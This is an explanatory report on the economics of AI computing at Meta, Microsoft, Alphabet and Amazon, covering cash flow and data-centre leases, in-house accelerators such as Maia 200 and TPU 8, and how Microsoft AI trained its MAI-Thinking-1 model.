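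Meta had no cloud business when it set up its superintelligence unit, so its researchers didn't have to compete with outside customers for chips. They do compete with advertising, which uses AI to choose what people see. Meta's return on AI still comes mainly from better advertising rather than selling computing power, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

The Muse assistant now also needs a share of Meta's computing power. Meta told investors in October that Muse was "very compute-intensive to run". The company expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let the assistant earn a profit once its revenue has grown. Until then, the more people use Muse, the more chips it will take from training and the more money it will lose.

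A company decides much of how its computing power will be divided when it orders chips and signs customer contracts, long before researchers need the chips. If Microsoft has promised a GPU to a customer for six years, it can't give that GPU to Suleyman's team next spring. A large training run also needs thousands of accelerators with very fast connections between them, so spare chips scattered over a dozen regions are of little use. The head of an in-house unit should therefore ask for a particular cluster with a delivery date, which is much more useful than a general promise of priority.

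### Cash, bonds and leases

*Free cash flow* is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. 王 reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion. Alphabet's result also reflected a European fine and stocks of TPU systems for sale, so AI construction doesn't explain all of it. The rating agency S&P expects a group that includes these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

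A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow, sell shares or cut something else. Meta is moving money from its loss-making virtual reality business and creating a new class of stock, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Microsoft said in October that it had not yet turned to the debt markets but might. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) noted that some of its rivals were already relying more heavily on capital markets.

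Companies can also get a data centre without borrowing the money themselves. Meta owns 20% of the Texas and Louisiana projects, or about $8.2 billion of their expected combined cost of $41 billion. Outside investors provide the rest, and Meta will pay rent. It set up the Louisiana venture in October 2025 with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Meta can leave that site after an initial four-year lease, but it has guaranteed the investors a minimum value, up to a cap, if it does. Meta would therefore bear much of the loss if it left and nobody else wanted the site, even though the debt is the venture's.

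Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. The purchase commitments are more than four times this year's capital expenditure. They cover several years of spending on energy and inventory as well as computing equipment, and are not counted in Alphabet's bond debt.

王 reports that S&P is watching debt-like contractual commitments, the risk of overcapacity, and whether demand will last. Some of that demand comes from labs that the platform companies have invested in. Amazon, for example, is a shareholder in Anthropic and a major supplier of its computing power, so it could lose both a customer and part of its investment if Anthropic ran short of money.

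The companies mainly answer that demand exceeds supply. Microsoft has said this all year, and Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan." Hood argued in July that Microsoft could slow its spending quickly if demand fell, because most of the money goes to processors, which arrive soon after Microsoft orders them. Her point is reasonable for Microsoft, but a company with commitments as large as Alphabet's has less room to slow down.

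Strong demand today is also weaker evidence of demand in the later years of a chip's six-year life. In January 2026 OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog, the work customers had contracted for but Microsoft had not yet delivered. The backlog grew 84% in the year to June, but only 25% without OpenAI. Microsoft's current income is much less concentrated, since nearly 90% of its cloud revenue that year came from customers other than frontier-model companies. A collapse at OpenAI would therefore hurt Microsoft's expected growth more than its current sales.

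Nadella seems aware of the precedent. He told analysts in July that everyone was reading *1873*, a book named after the year an American railway boom ended in a financial panic.

A fall in customer demand for rented chips wouldn't necessarily hurt the in-house units, because their researchers could use the idle chips at almost no extra cost, at least until the company had to save cash. Research would then be easier to cut than a service that customers had already paid for.

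### Idle chips, late power and rising debt

Chips lose value while they wait for electricity. In the gigawatt example, $35 billion of equipment with a six-year life loses almost $500 million in value each month it sits unused. Nadella admitted in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. A good measure is the time from a chip's delivery to its first useful work. Microsoft said it had cut this time by nearly 50% for new GPUs in its largest regions over the year to June 2026, and by about another 20% in the following quarter.

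Delays in getting computing capacity can make a company's finances look better for a while. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter was about $5 billion below plan because outside suppliers delivered late, and the lower spending helped its free cash flow. The delayed capacity should arrive in the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate. An in-house unit that was counting on those chips would lose months to its rivals, even though investors had welcomed the results.

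Spending normally rises before revenue does, so a gap between them in one year proves little. Debt that keeps growing faster than revenue after the new sites have opened is more worrying. Capital expenditure at AWS rose 102% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its revenue rose 39%. Meta's capital expenditure rose 80% and its revenue 26%. Microsoft's spending rose only 30%, against 48% for Azure's revenue, though late deliveries and the change in lease accounting held the spending figure down. Investors can check Amazon against Jassy's forecast. If AWS grows by much less than 40% in 2027 and 2028 while Amazon's debt keeps rising, the company has probably built more than its customers will pay for.

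## Designing chips in-house

In the gigawatt example, Nvidia receives $35 billion of the site's $55 billion cost. A platform company that replaced Nvidia's chips with its own could keep part of that money. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design accelerators, but Microsoft's Maia chips only run finished models. They can make Suleyman's models cheaper to offer, but he still needs Nvidia's chips to train them.

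### How an accelerator works

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. Suppose a tiny piece of a model receives the numbers 3 and 5, and its parameters for one output are 2 and 4. The output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. A real model handles thousands of inputs and outputs at each step, with a separate list of parameters for every output. These lists form a table, or matrix, and engineers call the calculation *matrix multiplication*.

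An ordinary processor can multiply inputs by parameters and add up the results, but it spends much of its time and electricity moving numbers around. Google's TPU instead has a grid of simple multipliers, each holding one parameter. Each multiplier multiplies an input by its parameter, adds the product to a running total from a neighbour, and passes on both the input and the new total. The chip can therefore fetch an input once and use it many times. In 2024 Google enlarged the grid from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256, so one grid now does 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle, four times as many as before. Nvidia's and Microsoft's chips arrange their multipliers differently but do the same job.

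Chips work faster with less precise numbers. An FP4 number takes up four bits and can have only 16 values, while FP8 uses eight bits and BF16 uses sixteen. Microsoft launched its Maia 200 chip in January 2026. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) reports that it runs twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8 and eight times as fast as in BF16. Four bits are often enough for *inference*, or running a trained model. Training usually needs more because it adjusts parameters by amounts too small for a coarse format to record, so a chip's FP4 speed is a poor guide to how well it trains models.

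The parameters sit in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of HBM and can read 7 terabytes a second from it. A much smaller memory on the processor, called SRAM, is over ten times faster, at 80 terabytes a second, according to Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 The Inference Efficiency Frontier Infographic* (2026). But SRAM holds only 272 megabytes, so software has to select what to keep there.

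### Memory limits running a model, arithmetic limits training

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion parameters for each token. If each parameter takes up half a byte, Maia 200 has to read 17.5 gigabytes of parameters to produce one token for one user, which takes 2.5 milliseconds. The calculations for that token require about 70 billion operations, which take 0.007 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 10.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the multipliers are idle more than 99% of the time.

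The operator can use that idle time by serving many people at once, because the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everyone's next token. In training, the chip normally processes thousands of tokens together. The last line of the table shows a hypothetical case in which Maia 200 trains the same model on 10,000 tokens at a time in BF16.

| Task | Time reading parameters | Time on arithmetic |
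|---|---|---|
| One token for one user | 2.5 ms | 0.007 ms |
| One token each for 360 users | 2.5 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Training on 10,000 tokens, reading the parameters three times | 30 ms | 1,700 ms |

Faster multipliers would speed up the training in this example but do almost nothing for the single user, who needs faster memory.

Mixture-of-experts models make inference harder still. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 962 billion total parameters, according to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*. At half a byte each, they fill 481 gigabytes, more than two Maia 200s can hold. Different users' tokens also need different blocks of parameters, so when serving many users at once, the chips read nearly all of them. Reading the parameters then takes as long as the arithmetic at about 10,000 simultaneous users instead of 360. Small services rarely have that many, which is one reason a company with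 popular products can run such a model more cheaply.

Several chips therefore have to share a model and exchange results over fast links. Microsoft connects Maia 200s directly in groups of four and joins up to 6,144 of them through Ethernet switches. Training uses the links more heavily because the chips must repeatedly combine their corrections to the parameters. Dighe and Levin write that Microsoft left out the costlier network that training needs. Google's training chips use optical switches, which can also replace a failed chip with a spare before the run resumes from its last saved state, according to the hardware site ServeTheHome.

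### The current chips compared

In April 2026, Google split its eighth TPU generation into the 8t, for training, and the 8i, for inference. The table compares both with Amazon's, Microsoft's and Nvidia's chips. Speeds are peak FP4 figures in petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second), and real workloads run slower. "Linked group" means the largest number of chips the maker connects with its fastest network.

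| Chip | FP4 speed | HBM | HBM bandwidth | Linked group | Main users | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 9,600 | Google, cloud customers | Designed for it; earlier TPUs trained Gemini |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,152 | Google, cloud customers | Designed to run models |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 144 | Amazon, Anthropic, other cloud customers | Anthropic trains on its predecessor, Trainium2 |
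| Microsoft Maia 200 | 10.1 | 216 GB | 7 TB/s | 6,144 | Microsoft | None; runs models only |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 576 | Cloud companies, most labs | Earlier Nvidia chips trained many frontier models |

The ranking depends heavily on precision. Maia 200 looks four times as fast as Trainium3 in FP4 but only twice as fast in FP8, because Trainium3 runs no faster in FP4 than in FP8, according to figures from 3DTested, a hardware site. The same may be true of Google's 8i. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 × 10¹⁸ FP8 operations per second for a group of 1,152 chips, or 10.1 petaFLOPS per chip, the same as the 8i's FP4 figure. If that is right, the 8i is twice as fast as Maia 200 in FP8.

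One Nvidia Rubin chip is nearly three times as fast as one of Google's TPU 8t chips. Tom's Hardware argues that Google makes up for this with the size of its groups, since training uses thousands of accelerators. A full group of 8t chips reaches 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, while 576 Rubins reach about 20 × 10¹⁸. The argument has some merit, but companies routinely join many Nvidia groups over a second network. Microsoft, for example, trained the base model of MAI-Thinking-1 on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200s at one site.

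Meta originally designed its MTIA chip to run the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The version it described in 2024 has 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory with a bandwidth of 0.2 terabytes per second, about 3% of Maia 200's. That suited models that look up many small items, but it would make a large language model very slow. Meta has since designed MTIA chips with much faster memory for generative AI, but it has not yet shown that it can train a frontier model on one.

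In October, Microsoft announced Maia 300, which succeeds Maia 200 and is also an inference chip. It has as much memory as Rubin and about 20% less bandwidth, and Microsoft intends to link 12,288 of the chips, according to Deutscher's *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (2026). Microsoft may install more than a million in 2027 for its own AI services, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026).

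### When a chip pays for itself

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes ten thousand or a million. Call this fixed cost D. It includes engineers, prototypes and software. Let p be the price of an Nvidia accelerator, c the cost of making one in-house chip, and r the share of the Nvidia chip's work that the in-house chip can do. Replacing one Nvidia chip takes 1/r in-house chips, so the design pays for itself once it has replaced

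D / (p − c/r) Nvidia chips.

The $35 billion in the gigawatt example buys 500,000 accelerators at $70,000 each, including a share of the racks and network. Nvidia's gross margin has been about 75%, which suggests that it spends about $17,500 to supply each one. A platform company buys in smaller volumes and usually pays a design partner, so suppose each of its chips costs $30,000, including the same share of the racks and network, and that D is $2 billion.

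| Work done compared with an Nvidia chip | Saving per Nvidia chip replaced | Nvidia chips to replace | In-house chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Two-thirds | $25,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Half | $10,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Less than 43% | None | Never pays | Never pays |

These are made-up costs, but the pattern holds for a wide range of them. The design cost matters less than people tend to assume, and performance matters a great deal. If a Maia 300 did half the work of a Rubin at these prices, a million of them would save Microsoft $5 billion before the $2 billion design cost. If it did 40%, Microsoft would lose money on every chip. (The sum leaves out the extra buildings and power that a larger number of chips may need.)

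A company can reach these volumes even if its own models fail. Microsoft said at launch that Maia 200 would run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models as well as its own. The chip programme still needs plenty of tokens to serve, but they don't have to come from a model built by Suleyman's team. Google and Amazon can spread their design costs further by renting or selling chips to other companies.

The formula leaves out any discount a company gets from Nvidia because it has a credible in-house chip. A company with a credible in-house model can likewise get a discount from a model supplier.

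### Designing the chip and the model together

Because Google trains Gemini and designs TPUs, its chip engineers can ask what the next Gemini will need. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in a conversation in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache can take up a lot of memory, and each user needs a separate one. *Our eighth generation TPUs* says that Google's engineers sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the KV caches of reasoning models, and based the 8t's network bandwidth on the needs of trillion-parameter training. Google Cloud claims that the 8i delivers 80% more inference per dollar than Google's previous TPU, but new generations usually improve on old ones, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from working closely with the Gemini team.

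Model designers can also adapt their models to the chip. In MAI-Thinking-1, only 13 of the 78 layers use the whole conversation, and the other 65 use just the last 512 tokens. Each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token in the KV cache. At one byte per number, the cache for a conversation of 262,144 tokens, about the longest the model can handle, takes up 7 gigabytes. It would take up 42 gigabytes if every layer used the whole conversation. With the model loaded in FP4, four linked Maia 200s would have room for about 54 such conversations instead of nine.

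But this saving works on anyone's chips. Microsoft AI took the pattern of layers from Google's Gemma 3 models, and its report describes fitting the model's design to the GPUs used to train it. A gain would count as co-design in the strict sense only if Microsoft couldn't get it by running the same model on Nvidia's hardware.

### What Microsoft's 1.4-fold gain measures

Microsoft's evidence for such a gain is a single measurement. In June, Suleyman (2026) said in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that Microsoft AI designs its models together with Maia 200 and was "already seeing a 1.4x efficiency boost from these efforts", which he linked to Microsoft's long-term self-sufficiency. The measurement behind this claim is in the technical report for MAI-Thinking-1. Maia 200 generated over 40% more tokens per second than Nvidia's GB200 when both ran that model with the same rack power budget.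 In July, Suleyman (2026) described the same result in *Optimizing the frontier* as 40% better performance per watt.

The figure therefore applies only to inference, since Microsoft trained the model on GB200s. It also compares two chips running one model, so it can't separate the benefit of co-design from the benefit of a chip built only for inference. Microsoft could test this by running a model it had not adapted to Maia, such as one of OpenAI's, on both chips. If Maia 200 also produced 40% more tokens with that model, co-design would have added nothing. The report doesn't give the length of the conversations or the speed each user got, and both can change the result a lot.

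A gain per watt also differs from a gain per dollar. With 1.4 times as many tokens per watt, Microsoft needs 29% less electricity for the same output. Electricity accounts for $0.7 billion of the $7.5 billion yearly cost in the gigawatt example, so the saving is about $0.2 billion, or under 3% of the total. But a site that can't get more power could produce 40% more tokens to sell, which is worth far more. Microsoft has been short of powered buildings, so it had good reason to measure tokens per watt. Dighe and Levin separately report 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware Microsoft was then using.

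GB200 is also no longer Nvidia's best product. For Maia 300, Microsoft again estimates a 40% advantage in tokens per megawatt, this time over "leading GPU-based systems", which Deutscher takes to mean Nvidia's. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners question the measure. One reason for caution is that an operator can raise tokens per watt on almost any chip by serving more people at once and making each wait longer.

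Microsoft's unit seems to save more by making models smaller than by changing chips. In a July post, Suleyman reported that the unit's specialised models often cut GPU costs by 50% to 90% in Microsoft's products, and that some run on Nvidia's old A100s and H100s. These are Microsoft's own figures for selected products. Still, a model small enough to run on an old chip can save money this year without a new chip.

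### How chip programmes fail

A new accelerator typically takes two or three years to design and put into service, while Nvidia now releases a faster one roughly every year. Suppose a company designs a chip to do two-thirds of the work of the Nvidia chip it will compete with, but finishes late. By then Nvidia sells one that does twice as much for the same price. The in-house chip works as designed, but it does only a third of the work of the new Nvidia chip, and by the formula above it can never recover its cost.

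Maia 200 came close to this kind of trouble. The Information reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had pushed mass production back from that year to 2026 after design changes and staff turnover. The chip launched in January with good specifications, but the delay shortened the time they were competitive. Meta gave up on its first in-house inference chip in 2022 after a disappointing small trial, and ordered Nvidia GPUs instead. That was expensive, but probably cheaper than installing hundreds of thousands of bad chips.

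Weak software can keep customers from using a good chip. Developers have written for Nvidia's CUDA software since 2007, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting the code that controls it. According to an internal Amazon document that Business Insider reported on in 2024, customers used Trainium chips 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic later became a very large Trainium user, but unlike most customers, it employs engineers who can write low-level code for an unfamiliar chip.

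Microsoft has tried to reduce this problem with software for Maia 200 that works with PyTorch, the toolkit most AI researchers already use, and includes a simulator so that teams could start before they had the chip. The company also replaced its own number formats with industry-standard ones, according to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*. But software has to decide what goes into the chip's fast memory and when, so Microsoft still has to tune each important new model. An in-house unit should ask how long that takes. If a model runs on Nvidia on its first day and on Maia four months later, Microsoft will serve it on Nvidia while demand grows fastest.

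The models a chip has to run can also change before the chip is ready. Microsoft began work on its first accelerator, Maia 100, before ChatGPT made large language models its most important workload. The chip came out in late 2023 with 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. The parameters of MAI-Thinking-1 would fill the memory of eight Maia 100s, compared with three Maia 200s. When Maia 100 came out, SemiAnalysis expected most of Microsoft's AI infrastructure to keep using Nvidia's GPUs in the medium term. In 2025 The Information reported that Maia 100 wasn't powering any of Microsoft's AI services.

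To guard against such changes, Microsoft simulated language-model workloads before Maia 200 existed, according to Microsoft's *Maia 200*. But a simulation can only include models that somebody has thought of. Google spreads the risk over several designs, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists two more in the eighth generation, one of them for very long conversations. Each extra design adds to the fixed costs, so only a company that uses very many chips can afford several.

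### Suppliers the company still needs

None of these companies manufactures its own accelerators. Taiwan's TSMC makes Maia, Trainium and the TPUs, as well as Nvidia's chips. Maia 300 needs TSMC's newest process, which the industry calls two-nanometre. If TSMC has no spare capacity, a company with its own design has to wait just as Nvidia does, and Nvidia is a much bigger customer. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of it would stop the supply of both in-house and Nvidia chips.

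High-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each Maia 300 has four computing chips and eight memory modules, so a million of them would need eight million modules. Microsoft can't avoid a memory shortage by designing its own processor, and it would pay any resulting price increase directly instead of through Nvidia.

Companies often design their chips with a partner. Broadcom worked on the TPU 8t and MediaTek reportedly on the 8i, according to heise online. Broadcom also works with Meta on MTIA, and Marvell has helped Amazon with Trainium. These partners supply circuits for links and memory that would take years to develop, and turn a design into something TSMC can make. They charge their own margin, which is part of why the cost per chip in the example was well above Nvidia's. A company that leaves its partner may have to redesign much of the chip, so it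 faces the same hold-up problem as a company that licenses a model.

All four companies still buy from Nvidia. Google offers customers Rubin systems alongside its TPUs. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the labs that run models on its previous generation of chips, although Anthropic can also use TPUs and Trainium. Google could probably train its next Gemini even if Nvidia stopped deliveries tomorrow. In that case, Microsoft could move more inference to Maia and give the freed GPUs to Suleyman's researchers, but they would be limited to the Nvidia chips Microsoft already had.

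## Training a frontier model from scratch

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1, its first large reasoning model, on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The technical report, published in June 2026, is more than a hundred pages long, and companies rarely describe a training run in such detail. The unit calls its method a *hill-climbing machine*. Researchers try a change on small models, keep it if it helps, and start the next round from the improved version. MAI-Thinking-1 was the first model produced this way.

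### Thirty trillion tokens of text

MAI-Base-1, the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, was trained on 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 22 trillion words, in its main pre-training run. The text came from web pages, books, academic papers, news and public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Another 3.55 trillion tokens followed in *mid-training*. The task was still to predict the next token, but the mixture was weighted towards science, mathematics and code. The passages also got longer, from 16,000 tokens at the start to 262,000 at the end, according to Lockwood's notes on the run.

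Microsoft has advertised this data as clean and commercially licensed. According to the technical report, only part of it is licensed, and the rest is publicly available. Microsoft's web crawler follows the instructions site owners leave for crawlers, but an owner who leaves none has not granted Microsoft a licence. Microsoft also does not publish the full list of datasets and suppliers, partly for legal and competitive reasons, so a bank worried about copyright cannot check much of what Microsoft says about the data.

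Much of the work was removing text. The web has many copies of the same passages, and a model trained on one passage hundreds of times tends to memorise it without learning the idea behind it. Exact copies are easy to remove. Microsoft AI also removed near-copies, pages built from a common template, and nearly identical documents that different people had written independently, such as students' solutions to a standard programming exercise. It cleaned Wikipedia less than usual because the model learned more from the site's raw markup, even though the markup is about three times as long as the plain text.

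Microsoft AI added no text written by language models to its pre-training data, and tried to filter such text out of what it collected. Some has surely got through, because the web pages run up to September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Language models did help clean some of the data, but they could only keep or cut passages.

### Choosing eight experts out of 512

Each token passes through MAI-Base-1's 78 layers in turn. Every second layer contains 512 *experts*, the separate blocks of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and the layer sends the token only to the eight with the highest scores. It then combines their results, giving more weight to those from higher-scoring experts. The experts develop their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them subjects, and these specialities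 often make little sense to a person.

Eight out of 512 experts is 1.6%, but the model uses 3.6% of its parameters for each token (34.7 billion out of 962 billion) because every token also goes through parts of the model that have no experts.

In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that happens to do well early in training receives more tokens, learns more from them and then receives still more, while other experts learn almost nothing. Developers therefore add a penalty to the training objective when the load is uneven. Microsoft AI found that the form of the penalty mattered much less than how the load was measured. Counting tokens across all the chips together worked best, because it allowed an uneven load on one chip as long as the load across the whole system was even.

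### Trying ideas on small models

To compare designs, Microsoft AI needs a measure that responds to small improvements. It takes text the model has never seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next. The *loss* is the average of −ln(p). If the model always gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss would be 0.69. At 25% it would be 1.39, and at 100% it would be zero.

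The unit combines nearly 40 private tests of this kind into one score. Coding makes up half of the score, science and mathematics together 35%, general knowledge 10% and languages other than English 5%. A unit that mainly wanted a friendly chatbot would have chosen different weights and would probably have ended up with a different model.

Public exam-style benchmarks are less useful for this purpose because their questions and answers are all over the web. Microsoft AI noticed that data meant to improve coding sometimes also raised scores on obscure general knowledge. Code shouldn't teach a model trivia, so the data most likely contained leaked test questions. When a model improves at something its new data isn't meant to cover, there is reason to suspect the same problem.

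The small models form a *scaling ladder*, a series of models that share one design. The number of layers determines nearly everything else about them, so a model with 12 layers has the same proportions as one with 78. The table gives estimates of the compute needed to train some of the models on the ladder, based on the rule of thumb from the first section. The estimates assume 100 tokens per active parameter for the small models and accelerators that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

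| Layers | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 365 million | 3.9 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 13 minutes |
| 30 | 2.6 billion | 58 billion | 4 × 10²¹ | 11 hours |
| 42 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.6 days |
| 66 | 21.7 billion | 615 billion | 2.8 × 10²³ | 33 days |
| 78 (MAI-Base-1 itself) | 34.7 billion | 962 billion | 7 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years |

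A team can test dozens of ideas on the smallest models in a day. But Microsoft AI warns that many ideas help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so it tests each change at several model sizes and looks for gains that last as the models grow.

MAI-Base-1, the final model, also trained on far more text for its size than most of the test models did, at about 865 tokens per active parameter compared with 100 to 200 for most design experiments. The unit considers that lower range close to the most compute-efficient way to reach a given loss, but it deliberately trained the final model for longer to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

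### The efficiency-gain measure

Suppose a new design lowers the loss from 0.918 to 0.910. That sounds like nothing. To find out what it's worth, Microsoft AI converts it into the training compute it would save. The unit first trains its existing design, the baseline, at several sizes and fits a curve to the results:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the company used, because no model can predict text perfectly. A describes how high above E the curve starts, and α describes how fast it falls. The *efficiency gain* is the compute the baseline would need to match the new design's loss, divided by the compute the new design used.

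This example calculation uses invented values of 0.4 for A, 0.1 for α and 0.6 for E, with compute measured in units of 10²⁰ FLOP.

1. With 10 units of compute, the baseline reaches a loss of 0.4 × 10^(−0.1) + 0.6 = 0.9177.
2. The new design also uses 10 units and reaches 0.9095.
3. To match that, the baseline would need (0.4 / (0.9095 − 0.6))^(1/0.1) = 13 units.
4. The efficiency gain is 13 / 10 = 1.3.

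So a fall of less than 1% in the loss is equivalent to 30% more compute. If the new design's loss had been 0.002 higher, at 0.9115, the gain would have dropped to 1.22. Small errors in a test or in the fitted curve can therefore make a useless idea look good, which is another reason to look for the same gain at several sizes.

Microsoft AI compared its layout, which has experts in every second layer, with two designs that have experts in every layer. The result may depend on whether the designs are compared by FLOP or by time.

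| Alternative design | Efficiency gain in FLOP | Efficiency gain in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, one of which handles every token | 1.03 | 0.82 |

A gain below 1 means the alternative is worse. In the first row, Microsoft's own layout could match the alternative with 94% of the FLOP, a minor advantage, and in 73% of the time, a big one. A run that takes ten days with Microsoft's layout would take almost fourteen with the alternative. In the second row, the alternative is 3% better on FLOP but still much worse on time.

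The gap between the columns means chips training the alternatives did about a fifth less arithmetic per second. The experts are on different chips, so each layer with experts must send tokens across the network and collect the results. Putting experts in every second layer halves the number of these exchanges, which probably explains most of the difference.

But the time figures depend on Microsoft's software as well as on the designs. A design that engineers have spent months speeding up will run faster than one they have only just tried. So Microsoft AI usually counts in FLOP, and switches to time when deciding what to run on the machines it has.

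These comparisons also used only models with 12 to 30 layers. If the largest was trained on 100 tokens per active parameter, it used roughly 1/1,700 of the compute of MAI-Base-1. A 3% lead in such small models could easily disappear at the scale of MAI-Base-1, but a 37% difference in time is much less likely to.

By the same measure, the largest tests showed efficiency gains over 256 experts per layer of about 1.19 with 512 experts and about 1.35 with 1,024. Microsoft AI chose 512 because 1,024 would nearly double the parameters that the chips have to hold in memory, and the company would pay for that memory for as long as it offered the model.

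### How long the training run took

The rule of thumb puts the compute for MAI-Base-1, including mid-training, at

6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Lockwood gives the exact number of accelerators as 8,192. Each GB200 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in BF16. If each averaged 40% of that, or 10¹⁵, together they would do 8.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish the run in just under ten days. Hardware fails constantly at this scale, and the run spent 90% of its time on useful training, so the estimate rises to about eleven days. At 20% utilisation, which is quite possible for a model whose experts are spread over many chips, the run would take about 22 days.

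Eleven days on these chips cost about $3.7 million at the $1.72 per chip-hour worked out for the gigawatt site. That is a tiny fraction of a programme budget of billions of dollars, and quoting the cost of a final run as the cost of a model is badly misleading. The accelerators alone would cost about $570 million to buy at the price assumed earlier. The company also pays for the experiments on the ladder, abandoned runs, data, reinforcement learning and researchers.

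### Three specialists and one model

After mid-training, MAI-Base-1 could predict text well but had not been trained to reason through problems step by step. Microsoft AI went straight to reinforcement learning, skipping the faster route of first training the model on worked solutions from a stronger one.

In a common version of the method, the model writes several solutions to one problem, and a program checks the answers. Suppose two of eight solutions are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The average score is then 0.25. The right solutions scored 0.75 above average, so the software adjusts the parameters to make their tokens more likely. The wrong ones scored 0.25 below, so their tokens become a little less likely. Then the model tries another problem.

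If all eight solutions are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. A model without examples to imitate has to find some right answers by itself, so the developers need problems that are just within its reach, and harder ones as it improves. Microsoft AI continued this training for thousands of steps. It describes the improvement as *log-linear*, which means the score rises by a similar amount each time the number of steps doubles. If going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds five points, the next five points take 2,000 more steps and the five after that take 4,000.

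The unit ran this process separately for three specialist models: one for scientific and mathematical reasoning, one for writing software and using tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. The separation makes sense because the rewards are so different. A program can check a sum at once, but judging whether a reply is helpful depends on people's preferences, and a software task may take hundreds of actions before anything can be tested. Helpfulness and safety also conflict, since a model can avoid every dangerous request by refusing everything. Microsoft AI lists balancing the two among its main technical difficulties. Separate runs let the teams work in parallel and prevent a badly designed reward in one field from harming training in the others.

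Customers want one model, though. Bouchard, who writes explanations of AI research, describes the specialists as teachers that Microsoft merged back into a single model. In this kind of merging, the final model usually learns from each specialist's answers in that specialist's field, and it may lose some ability in the process. A board that hears about a specialist's excellent score should ask for the merged model's score on the same test, because customers will get the merged model.

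### What refusing distillation costs and buys

Microsoft's claim of independence means only that it used no other developer's model to teach its own. As Bouchard points out, the company doesn't claim to have avoided all machine-made training material. It trained later versions of the model on outputs from earlier ones, used some artificial environments for practice, and had its own specialist models teach the final model.

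Microsoft AI also used several other tools and designs from outside the company. The *tokenizer*, the component that cuts text into tokens, is OpenAI's published o200k_base, with a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. Microsoft AI had trained its own tokenizers and seen some improvement from them, but it chose OpenAI's because that one worked with its existing tools and routines. It used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to help find documents with similar content. Nvidia researchers devised the technique that shrinks each token's data before it is sent to the experts, and the pattern of layers came from Google.

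None of this undermines the claim. Nearly every lab borrows published methods, a tokenizer contains no knowledge of physics or law, and OpenAI can't take back one it has published. But the choice of tokenizer suggests how closely Microsoft's internal tools were built around OpenAI's models, and Microsoft gave up a little quality to keep using those tools.

Training without distillation takes more time and compute. The model has to learn by trial and error what it could have copied from another model in a fraction of the steps, and its first version will probably be weaker than a distilled one of the same size. In return, Microsoft can tell nervous customers and OpenAI where the model's abilities came from. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* also argues that developers who can't account for what shaped a model can't fully understand its behaviour or credibly improve it.

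The technical report makes the stronger claim that imitated intelligence lacks the robustness needed for long runs of reinforcement learning. That may be right, but it needs a direct experiment. Researchers could run reinforcement learning on two copies of the same base model, only one of them first trained on another model's reasoning, and see which improves for longer.

The more convincing benefit is practice, which Scott found Microsoft lacked in 2019. A team that copies another lab's reasoning skips the part of the work it will have to do alone if it overtakes that lab or loses access to it.

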